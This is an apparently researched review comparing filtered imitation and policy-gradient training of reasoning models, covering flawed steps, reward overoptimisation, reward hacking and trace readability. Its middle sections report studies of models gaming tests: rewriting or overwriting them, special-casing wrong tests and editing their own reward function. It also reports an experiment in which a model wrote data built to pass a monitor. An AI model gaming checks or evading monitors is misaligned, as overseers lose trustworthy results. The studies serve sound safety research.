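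Direct comparisons of the two training methods don't settle the matter, because none of these studies compares flawed steps after filtered imitation and after policy gradient. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems and found GRPO 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Giving the fine-tuning three rounds of fresh samples closed about 30% of the gap on one set of problems. The rest may come from GRPO's use of failed attempts, but GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times and had a higher learning rate. Chaudhry did not check the reasoning steps. Ye and colleagues trained a model with RAFT++ but audited the reasoning only for versions of GRPO.

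Filtered imitation can also use failures indirectly. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on both right and wrong samples, then used it to select what the main model would imitate. The reward model lowered trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% in the few-shot runs, so failed samples can improve reasoning without penalizing the model that generated them. V-STaR, described in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), likewise trains a verifier on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

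### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Step-level filters are still crude. When Ye and colleagues used their step scores to discard the worse half of a model's traces with correct answers, they removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that discarding half at random would have removed. This lowered the flawed share from 26% to about 18%. After training with the filter, 6% of correct test answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 8% for GRPO. The same filter raised the average accuracy of RAFT++ from 37.8% to 39.3% with eight samples per problem.

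Mang and colleagues got larger effects by replacing the outcome reward in PPO with a reward model that scores each trace from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer and more detailed derivations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so some of the gain could reflect that model's preferences, although a comparison with human ratings showed no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

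Step scores are riskier as rewards than as filters. When Ye and colleagues added them to GRPO's reward, the model wrote long, repetitive traces that raised its average score, and its accuracy fell to 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for plain GRPO and 51.7% for their better filter. Ding and colleagues tried rewarding the proportion of correct steps before the first error, and the model learned to leave out uncertain steps. They got better results with a reward of 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. While most samples fail, 0 is above the group's average, so training still makes correct answers with flawed reasoning more likely. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, 0 is below the average and training makes those flawed solutions less likely.

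## Which method leads to more reward hacking?

Both methods can teach a model to cheat when the check accepts cheating. No published experiment appears to have used both methods in the same hackable environment and compared how often the models cheat. The closest evidence is an older comparison of two ways to optimise against a reward model. The other evidence comes from experiments that tested one method alone or used both in sequence.

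### Best-of-n against PPO

A reward model only approximates human preferences, so raising its score eventually stops improving responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens under PPO and under best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Having people judge so many responses would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score of the results. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept improving.

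To put the two methods on one scale, they measured the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n this has an exact formula. Let $u$ be a response's rank among everything the model might write, from 0 for the worst proxy score to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

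$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=8$ this gives $2.08-0.875=1.20$ nats. The value grows slowly with $n$, to 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. The formula assumes that no two responses tie. Ties are common under a pass-or-fail check, and selection then can't move the distribution further than $\ln(1/P)$, however many samples the program draws.

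With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the curves that fitted the gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for each method and each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The shapes differ most after the peak. At twice the distance of its peak, best-of-n has lost its entire gain. PPO at twice the distance of its own peak still has 61% of its gain, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

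This does not make PPO the safer method. PPO moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same improvement, partly because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. Some of that movement may have nothing to do with reward, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher than that of best-of-n. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score that PPO reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

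Later work suggests that the problem is not specific to PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found that the PPO curve also fit well for methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the true gain over the starting model can't exceed

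$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $p$ the fraction of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithmic term, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as much data extends the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for policy tilting, which reweights responses by their scores. The amount of information in the reward model may therefore matter more than the choice of optimiser, although tilting is an idealisation and a real PPO run may give different results.

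### Selecting samples and training on them

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) classes best-of-n sampling as an inference-time method, meaning that it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer has to generate $n$ samples for every question, but can stop selecting at any time and return the first sample instead. Filtered imitation trains the model to write the selected samples directly, so patterns in those samples can appear in answers to questions that no reward model scored.

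Selection also accumulates over repeated rounds of training. Suppose a model learns to reproduce the best of 8 samples exactly, and the developer then picks the best of 8 samples from the trained model. That response is equivalent to the best of 64 samples from the original model. After five such rounds, the model writes what best-of-32,768 would have selected, a KL divergence of 9.4 nats from the original model. Restarting fine-tuning from the base model each round does not prevent this, because the training samples still come from the latest model. Actual fine-tuning copies its data imperfectly, so real results will differ, but a method like RAFT, which keeps the highest-scoring response in each round, can in principle move far along the best-of-n curve.

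When filtered imitation uses a pass-or-fail check, further rounds change nothing once every sample passes. How many of those samples still cheat depends on how much of the model's original success came from cheating.

### How training changes the share of hacks

Suppose a model solves a programming problem honestly 30% of the time, overwrites the tests 10% of the time and fails the remaining 60%. These are the probabilities used earlier for clear, terse and wrong traces, with the hack in place of the terse trace. Exact filtering therefore raises the hack rate from 10% to 25%, while policy-gradient training to a 99% pass rate lowers it to 4%.

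The comparison reverses if the honest solutions are spread over many approaches. The next table applies the same idealised dynamics as before.

| Before training | Hack rate after exact filtering | Hack rate after policy gradient to a 99% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hack 10%, one honest approach at 30% | 25% | 4% |
| Hack 10%, ten honest approaches at 3% each | 25% | 54% |
| Hack 30%, one honest approach at 10% | 75% | 95% |

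The model starts with the same pass rate and hack rate in the first two rows. Filtering treats both rows alike, but policy gradient favours the most common single option. In the second row that option is the hack, even though three quarters of the successes are honest.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also found that results depended on the starting point, in simulations of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual name for policy gradient with an automatic check. The check accepted two thirds of responses at the start of every run. When the initial hack share was 0.1, correctness improved along with acceptance. At 0.3, correctness rose at first and fell later, and at 0.5 it fell throughout. All three models could already hack before training, so a few hacks in a model's samples are not enough to predict that reinforcement learning will make it less accurate.

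The simulations also show why neither method can correct a faulty check by itself. They kept one training run fixed and changed only which accepted responses counted as truly correct. The rewards and the trained model stayed the same, but correctness rose under one assignment and eventually fell under another. A method that learns only from acceptance has no information to distinguish these cases.

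In real models, training may also favour a hack because it works on many problems. An honest solution to one programming problem is usually useless for the next, but a line that makes every test pass works for both. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this with a check that accepted the correct answer and certain wrong strings. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong string but kept the rate of false acceptance constant. Hacking increased with sharing in all three training setups, at every learning rate for which training converged. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, so it depends on shared weights. Filtered imitation also trains one set of weights on all problems, so we would expect it to favour shared hacks too, but the experiment tested only reinforcement learning.

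Hard problems increase the risk of reward hacking, just as they increase the risk of flawed reasoning. If a model solves a problem honestly in 0.1% of attempts and hacks it in 1%, hacks make up 91% of its successes. A developer who gives hard problems extra weight will therefore also collect more hacks.

### Expert iteration on tasks that reward cheating

Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo show that filtered imitation can spread reward hacking to new tasks. Researchers wrote eight sets of multiple-choice tasks in which the highest-scoring answer was dishonest or otherwise undesirable. In one set, the model scored a point for agreeing with a person's mistaken belief. In another, it had to choose between a good program that failed an incorrect test and a list of special cases that passed every test. They trained the model on four of the sets and evaluated it on the other four.

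The model reasoned in a scratchpad that did not affect the score. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers sampled five completions per prompt, kept the highest-scoring one and fine-tuned the model on 100 examples from each training set. Hacking on the four held-out sets became 2.6 times as frequent on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on a task about hiding an incriminating email to 19 points on the task about choosing a program. After training, the model more often used the scratchpad to discuss what the other person believed and how someone would evaluate the response.

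These tasks are an extreme case because the check rejected honest answers. Every sample that passes such a check is a hack, so exact filtering would push the hack rate on the training prompts to 100%. In an ordinary coding environment, honest solutions also pass, so the filtered dataset can contain both honest solutions and hacks. The experiment is good evidence that imitated hacks generalise, but it provides little evidence about how often a typical filter would let them in. It also had no policy-gradient run for comparison.

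How a developer obtains the samples can also affect reward hacking. McKee-Reid et al. (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, let GPT-4o-mini reflect on its earlier attempts and their rewards before trying again, then used the highly rewarded outputs for expert iteration. This may have made the model more likely to learn to game its tasks than standard expert iteration would, and in very rare cases the model edited its own reward function. Filtered imitation can only copy hacks that appear in the samples, and reflection can add hacks that the model would rarely write on a first attempt.

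### A few hacks in the fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a filter lets through a few hacks and reinforcement learning follows. In its environment, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives two Python files, one with a blank for the expression and one with the test. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate calculation checks whether the model solved the original puzzle, so the researchers could count hacks exactly without using that information in training.

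The researchers first collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the editable test. About 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks, because o4-mini occasionally cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't find a correct expression. They fine-tuned several smaller models on the kept solutions and then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles.

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but most began to exploit the test within 100 steps of GRPO. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of puzzles under greedy decoding and 85.0% at a temperature of 1. Without the fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to hack under GRPO. Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with GRPO alone learned to hack.

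Models varied widely in their susceptibility to reward hacking. Llama3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the hacks, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the researchers raised the share of hacks to 5%, 10% or 20% in a fixed set of 2,000 solutions, small models that had been resistant began to hack too. One of these, Llama3.2-3B, ended at a hacking rate of about 80% with every mixture, and a larger share of hacks only made the hacking start sooner.

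The imitation data supplied both the hack and its form, since Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that discovered hacking through GRPO alone changed the target. Imitation barely changed the measured hack rate, but GRPO then multiplied it. Exact filtering of the model's own samples should raise the rate much less. If a model passes 60% of the time and 1% of all its attempts are hacks, filtering raises the hack rate to 1.7%, and further rounds leave it there. Khalifa and colleagues did not replace GRPO with further rounds of filtered imitation to test this.

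The hack also won despite starting near zero, although under the three-option calculation it should have lost to a more common honest solution. A plausible reason is that the calculation leaves out the effect of shared weights. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle, while each honest solution requires a new search for the right expression. As hacking spread, some models also stopped using correct solutions that they could previously find.

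The reward hacking carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Another language model judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. The share of hacks rose from 3% before any training to 38% after GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after GRPO. The models copied expected outputs into their code instead of rewriting the tests, so they had learned something broader than a single way of hacking.

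Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data largely solved the problem. Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate then stayed near zero throughout GRPO, and the model correctly solved about 78% of puzzles, the best result among the remedies that Khalifa and colleagues compared. A fixed dataset has the practical advantage that a developer can run a resource-intensive check once, before training, whereas policy gradient keeps producing new samples that need checking.

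Penalizing hacks during GRPO also helped. When the researchers reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.75, the hack rate fell below 20% while honest performance continued to improve. Larger penalties worked better, but GRPO discourages a hack that earns 0.25 only when the group's average reward exceeds 0.25.

### Cheating learned from clean answers

Filtering out every hack can still leave a dataset that trains a model to hack, because the traces may contain reasoning about hacks that the answers don't carry out. In a 2025 experiment that demonstrated this, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong, so that only a program with a special case for that test could pass them all. With a system prompt encouraging it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, the model hacked 28% of the time.

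The researchers then built a training set with no hacks. They drew ten samples per problem, used a language model to select honest solutions, and checked the selections by hand, catching two or three hacks that the model had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions in two ways, either with the original system prompt or with its encouragement to hack removed. The traces and answers were the same in both cases.

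With the original prompt, training reduced hacking, but with the plain prompt it significantly increased hacking on new problems from the same distribution, although every answer in the training data was honest. The reasoning traces may explain why. The model mentioned the tests in half of them, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one test was wrong in 20%. In some traces, it considered adding a special case but then wrote the correct program.

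An example with invented numbers shows how training on honest answers could have this effect. Suppose that, under the plain prompt, the model discusses the tests in 10% of its traces, and that it hacks in 40% of those and 2% of the others, for an overall hack rate of 5.8%. If training on the honest solutions raises the share of traces that discuss the tests to 50%, the overall hack rate rises to 10.5%, even if training also halves the rate within each group. The result is different for a model that starts out discussing the tests in 90% of its traces and hacking in 60% of those. If training brings that share down to 50% and halves both hack rates, its overall rate falls from about 54% to 15.5%.

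GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini also hacked more when trained on GPT-4o-mini's traces with the plain prompt than with the original prompt. Compared with before training, the plain prompt raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in the other two, which had hacked often to begin with. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so part of it may depend on subtle regularities that only the model that wrote the text picks up. But the transfer to other models suggests that the visible reasoning matters too.

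The evidence is still thin. The training set had only 146 samples, and the experiment covered one programming task and a multiple-choice variant of it. The researchers also reported that training on clean answers with the plain prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. That comparison is less striking because the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, and a model trained this way may learn to hack mainly when asked. Most importantly, the researchers did not train a model on the answers without the traces. If hacking still rose in that case, the reasoning could not be the whole cause.

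The result depends on changing the prompt, which most filtered imitation doesn't do, though STaR does for its hinted traces. The GPT-4o-mini study says this mechanism probably doesn't explain hacking in current frontier models.

Screening the full text also has limits, because data that passes the screen can still make a model misaligned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by placing the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment doesn't measure how often harmless-looking traces cause problems by accident, since ordinary samples from a model in training aren't selected to fool a monitor.

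### Hacks that are too rare to reinforce

Policy gradient, like filtered imitation, can strengthen a hack only after the model has produced it. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models on them, chiefly models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Across many variations, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between scores on the exploitable and secure checks grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward, and some of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the exploitable check missed.

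The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the exploits. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about a quarter of the problems, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. A model's family may therefore affect how easily hacking spreads under imitation as well as under reinforcement learning.

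A follow-up by EleutherAI measured the hack rate on new kinds of exploit during supervised training of GPT-OSS-20b on exploits. The rate was about 0.03% at the first checkpoint, 1.1% at the fourth and 61% at the last one measured. Most of the earliest hacks looked accidental, with no exploit-related words in the trace.

At a rate of 0.03%, a group of 16 samples has about a 0.5% chance of containing a hack. If the model fails the problem in every other sample, GRPO gives the hack a large advantage because it is the only success. A training step with 256 prompts and 16 samples for each would include about one such hack on average, so a large run can keep reinforcing a behaviour that looks negligible in a small evaluation. A filter that draws 96 samples for one problem would encounter the same hack about 3% of the time.

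Simpler loopholes are much easier to find. In another environment, Qwen3-4B could overwrite the function that evaluated its programs, and it learned to do so under GRPO within 80 to 100 steps in every observed run. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied a similar loophole, in which the model could define its own test function and earn full reward with an empty one. After standard GRPO, with the training prompt, 49.8% of responses combined such a function with a wrong solution. Adding a regularizer to the training objective reduced this rate to nearly zero and largely preserved the gain in accuracy.

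Policy-gradient algorithms also differ in how much reward hacking they produce. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with DAPO and RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other samples. With a 2-billion-parameter model, GRPO was much more robust to exploitable rewards than the other two. With 8 billion parameters, DAPO was about as robust as GRPO, and RLOO was still less robust. The paper's explanation is that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards, which slows both learning and exploitation. But at the smaller size GRPO also gained reward most slowly, so it may have seemed safer partly because it had optimised less. Any comparison with filtered imitation would have the same problem unless the models had reached equal reward.

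### Weak tests under both methods

*HardTestGen* (2025) comes closest to testing both methods in one setting, though it measures accuracy, not hacking. It generated stronger tests for programming problems and used them in rejection sampling and in reinforcement learning. For rejection sampling, it trained versions of Qwen3-4B on different sets of 5,000 samples. Training on samples that passed the stronger tests slightly reduced pass@1 on new problems but clearly improved pass@5 and pass@10. Training on samples that failed those tests reduced pass@1 more, and training on randomly chosen samples reduced it most.

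In reinforcement learning, the stronger tests improved the model's overall performance, while the tests from TACO, an existing collection of programming problems, made it worse. So a poor check harmed the model under both methods. But the size of the harm isn't comparable, because the two experiments used different training data and had no common level of reward. Weak tests also accept honest programs with bugs, so a fall in accuracy could mean either that the model has learned to write such programs or that it has learned to cheat.

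## Which method keeps reasoning traces readable?

Filtered imitation probably makes it easier to keep traces readable, mainly because a developer can remove the unreadable ones before training on the rest. The usual check on the final answer doesn't remove them, since a correct answer passes even if the reasoning before it is a jumble of words. The evidence is indirect, because no published experiment appears to have trained the same model with each method and scored how readable its traces became.

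### Unreadable traces in released models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Qwen's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, then gave coherent final answers. Anthropic's Claude models wrote notably more legible traces. Among models trained in the same way, larger models tended to write less legible traces. Traces also became less legible as questions got harder.

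Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the traces, giving higher scores to less legible ones. The main test of R1 used 100 science questions from GPQA Diamond without their answer options. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models trained to imitate R1. Smaller models tended to be more legible anyway, so the imitation-trained models' lower score may not be a result of imitation.

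The result for R1 did not hold up when the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. R1's weights are public, so many companies host the model, and a badly configured server can make it produce strings of unrelated words.

| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
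| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the second host scored above 5. On the questions where the original traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% from the second host. This difference suggests that the first host was running a damaged version of the model. Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, and added that the grader had sometimes given high scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. The new run covered only R1. Jose suspects that the results for QwQ depend less on the host, but isn't confident.

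Jose also tested whether the odd passages helped the models. Cutting traces off at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, so the models seemed to use the text that followed. But this test compared garbled reasoning with no further reasoning, so it doesn't show whether clear text would have helped more, as it apparently did for R1 with the second host. When Jose drew 100 samples for each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness had very little overall correlation, though on many individual questions the more legible traces were either more likely or less likely to be correct.

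The ranking of models also depends on how researchers define legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening of a stronger model's trace and measured how often they then reached the right answer. They averaged the results over openings of different lengths, using 84,396 traces from 12 models. R1 came third and QwQ fourth, although both had done badly in Jose's study. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 came tenth, and GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, came eleventh.

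This measure gives higher scores to traces that spell out every step, so a long, repetitive trace can outscore a concise one that an expert would find clear. R1's traces ranked eleventh for brevity. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed similar after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, but neither study gives a reliable ordering of training methods.

### Drift with no pull towards ordinary language

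An outcome reward is the same for a plain trace and an oddly worded one that reach the same answer. If odd wording doesn't affect success, training neither encourages nor discourages it on average. But chance differences between batches can make it more common, and nothing in the reward reverses this, so a model's language can drift over a long run. A KL penalty limits this drift, though many recent runs use a weak one or none.

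*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the earlier DeepSeek report, describes training R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 samples each. These samples, about 5.3 million in total, gave R1-Zero plenty of opportunity to drift from the language of its starting model, and the KL penalty did little to prevent this because the reference model kept changing.

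Like policy-gradient training, filtered imitation doesn't favor plain wording over odd wording when it checks only the answer. But the way it is usually run leaves less room for drift. A model that closely fits a fixed set of correct samples uses odd wording about as often as the samples do, and restarting from the base model discards any odd habits that don't appear in them. A method such as RAFT++, which takes small steps on fresh batches and never restarts, should drift much as policy gradient does.

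Filtered imitation protects against aimless drift better than against messy reasoning that raises the pass rate. Suppose that 5% of a model's traces are messy, and that messy traces pass 60% of the time and tidy ones 40%. Filtering raises the messy share to 7.3%. If each round uses new problems with the same pass rates, the ratio of messy to tidy traces grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, even with restarts, and the messy share reaches 29% after five rounds.

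### Compression under length penalties

Long traces cost money, so some developers reduce the reward for them. A model trained this way may drop words, invent abbreviations and leave out steps, and its traces can resemble private notes.

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-V3.2 with a length penalty. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's traces start in nearly complete sentences and become clipped as they go on. Verbs such as "is" and "are" become rarer, and so do spaces after punctuation.

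The model doesn't seem to be inventing an efficient code when it abbreviates. It shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each full word takes one token and each abbreviation takes two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, and restoring the full words reduced it to 89. The traces also contain occasional Chinese phrases with a wrong character that sounds like the right one, a common mistake when people type Chinese on a phonetic keyboard. The model doesn't use a keyboard, so it probably learned both habits from people's hurried notes. This shorthand is harder to read than an essay, but a patient reader can still follow it.

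Compression also doesn't explain the strangest examples well. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and repeating a word uses more tokens.

Filtered imitation applies the same pressure whenever the filter selects for short traces, as Rath and colleagues' filter did. A filter that checks only the answer does not directly select for them. The risk here comes from the developer's preference for brevity, which can enter through either method.

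### Text left over from earlier in training

Training can also preserve text that no longer has a function, because the text once accompanied successful answers. Researchers call this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with vestigial organs.

The idea draws on an experiment in which a model approved or denied loan applications. The model was rewarded for decisions that followed a hidden rule, such as approving Canadian applicants and denying Americans. It wrote a trace before each decision, but the trace did not affect the reward. After reinforcement learning, a researcher made the model answer without writing a trace. It still made the right decision most of the time, and its accuracy fell only slightly, so it no longer needed most of what it had been writing.

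An example with made-up numbers shows how such text could survive. Suppose that early in training the model mentions nationality in 10% of its traces, and decides correctly 90% of the time when it does and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall success rate is 54%. Traces that mention nationality succeed 36 points more often than that, so policy gradient makes the mention more common. Later, the model learns to respond to nationality without mentioning it. Once it succeeds 95% of the time either way, policy gradient on average stops changing how often it mentions nationality. The model may keep doing so in half its traces or in a tenth of them, depending on how often it did at that point.

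The rule also affected the reasoning in the traces. In one version, the model earned reward for approving applicants with a positive net income, as an ordinary lender might. In another, it earned reward for approving those with a negative net income. A model is unlikely to write that it will approve someone because they are losing money, so in its early successes under the second rule, it mostly gave some other argument, and training reinforced that argument.

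The loan experiment used only reinforcement learning, but the mechanism should work under filtered imitation too. With the same early numbers, filtering raises the share of traces that mention nationality from 10% to 16.7%. Once mentioning nationality makes no difference to success, filtering leaves that share unchanged. STaR's hinted traces are an extreme case, because the answer is already in the prompt and the model may not need any of the reasoning it writes.

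Leftover text can be readable, as it was in the loan experiment. It harms readability only if the text that happened to accompany success was strange or repetitive. Leftover text is most likely on simple tasks, where a model can reach the answer without writing anything. A length penalty would tend to remove it, but would also push the model to compress its traces.

### How DeepSeek-AI repaired R1-Zero's traces

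The final DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented case of a developer using filtered imitation to make traces readable after reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues report test scores for R1-Zero and for the model after each later stage of training.

| Model | Last stage of training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | GRPO on the base model | 77.9 | 75.8 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
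| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a small set of readable traces | 59.0 | 66.1 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| R1 Dev2 | GRPO with a language reward | 74.0 | 70.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 77.3 | 64.6 |
| R1 | GRPO on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 71.5 | 78.8 | 65.9 |

CNMO is another mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

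According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, R1-Zero may have mixed English and Chinese because its base model was trained mostly on text in those two languages. If so, the mixing is a milder problem than an invented language would be, because a bilingual reader could follow much of it.

For the next model, DeepSeek-AI went back to the base model and first trained it on a small set of readable traces, a step known as a cold start. The team gave R1-Zero thousands of prompts, sampled several traces for each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Simple rules removed traces that repeated themselves or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote many more using these as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated traces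 into the language of the question.

A filter can only select from what a model has written, but this stage also rewrote traces, which can introduce wording the model would rarely produce. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because the developers thought users would find that more engaging. A friendly human voice makes a trace easier to read, but according to the supplement, it may also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

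The cold start lowered scores on the hardest reasoning tests, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the dataset. The following stage of reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss. It added a new reward to the one for correctness:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

The effect of the language reward depends on the rest of the group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of four answers are right, and one of the right ones has a trace with 10% of its words in another language. Adding the accuracy and language rewards gives 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The two right answers get advantages of 1.10 and 0.89, so training still strongly reinforces the mixed trace. If all four answers are right and one trace is equally mixed, the rewards are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0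 and 1.9, and the mixed trace gets an advantage of −1.73. The language reward therefore matters most on problems that the model has already learned to solve.

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 with a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language. In a comparison of training with and without it, the reward slightly reduced performance, and DeepSeek-AI accepted the loss to make the traces more readable. The reward measures only which language the words are in, so a trace of random English words would get the maximum score for an English question.

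DeepSeek-AI then sampled responses from the model this stage produced and kept only the correct ones. Because the output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", the team also dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, and the team added about 200,000 of other kinds. Training on this set raised the AIME score from 74.0 to 78.1, so the model still improved at mathematics despite the strict readability filter.

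Reinforcement learning could still make the traces less readable after this repair. Language mixing often appeared during the last stage, particularly when the prompts covered several languages, and the team kept the language reward. It also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures at this stage led to incoherent text.

More readable traces did not come with consistently lower scores. The final model scored well below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA, slightly above it on AIME, and far above it on programming. Each stage also changed the training data and the mix of tasks, so we can't attribute any of these differences to readability alone. Guo and colleagues don't report a readability score for each stage. The evidence that the repair worked is mainly the developers' own description, along with the clean traces that nostalgebraist obtained from R1.

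A readability filter requires a larger change to the model, and more samples, when fewer of the model's correct traces are readable. If 80% are readable, selecting them adds $\ln(1/0.8)=0.22$ nats to the KL divergence from the model that produced them. If only 5% are readable, it adds 3.0 nats, and the developer must draw about twenty correct samples to keep one. Readability is therefore much easier to restore early, before unusual language has spread to nearly every trace.

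### Readability filters in other open models

A survey of published training recipes for six open-weight model families found that DeepSeek's approach is common. Nearly all the developers began with supervised training on long reasoning traces, encouraged readability in some way, and trained on human preferences after the reasoning stage.

| Model | Supervised training on traces | Other pressure on traces |
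|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Correct and readable traces, some of them rewritten | Language reward, and a safety reward model that read the traces |
| Qwen3 | Traces without guesswork, incomprehensible text or a mismatch with the answer | Not stated |
| GLM-4.5 | Traces from three specialist models, combined into one model | Not clear |
| MiniMax-M1 | Long traces, with few details given | A reward model that scored the traces |
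| Llama Nemotron | Long traces | Not clear |
| Kimi K2 | Examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour | A heavy length penalty |

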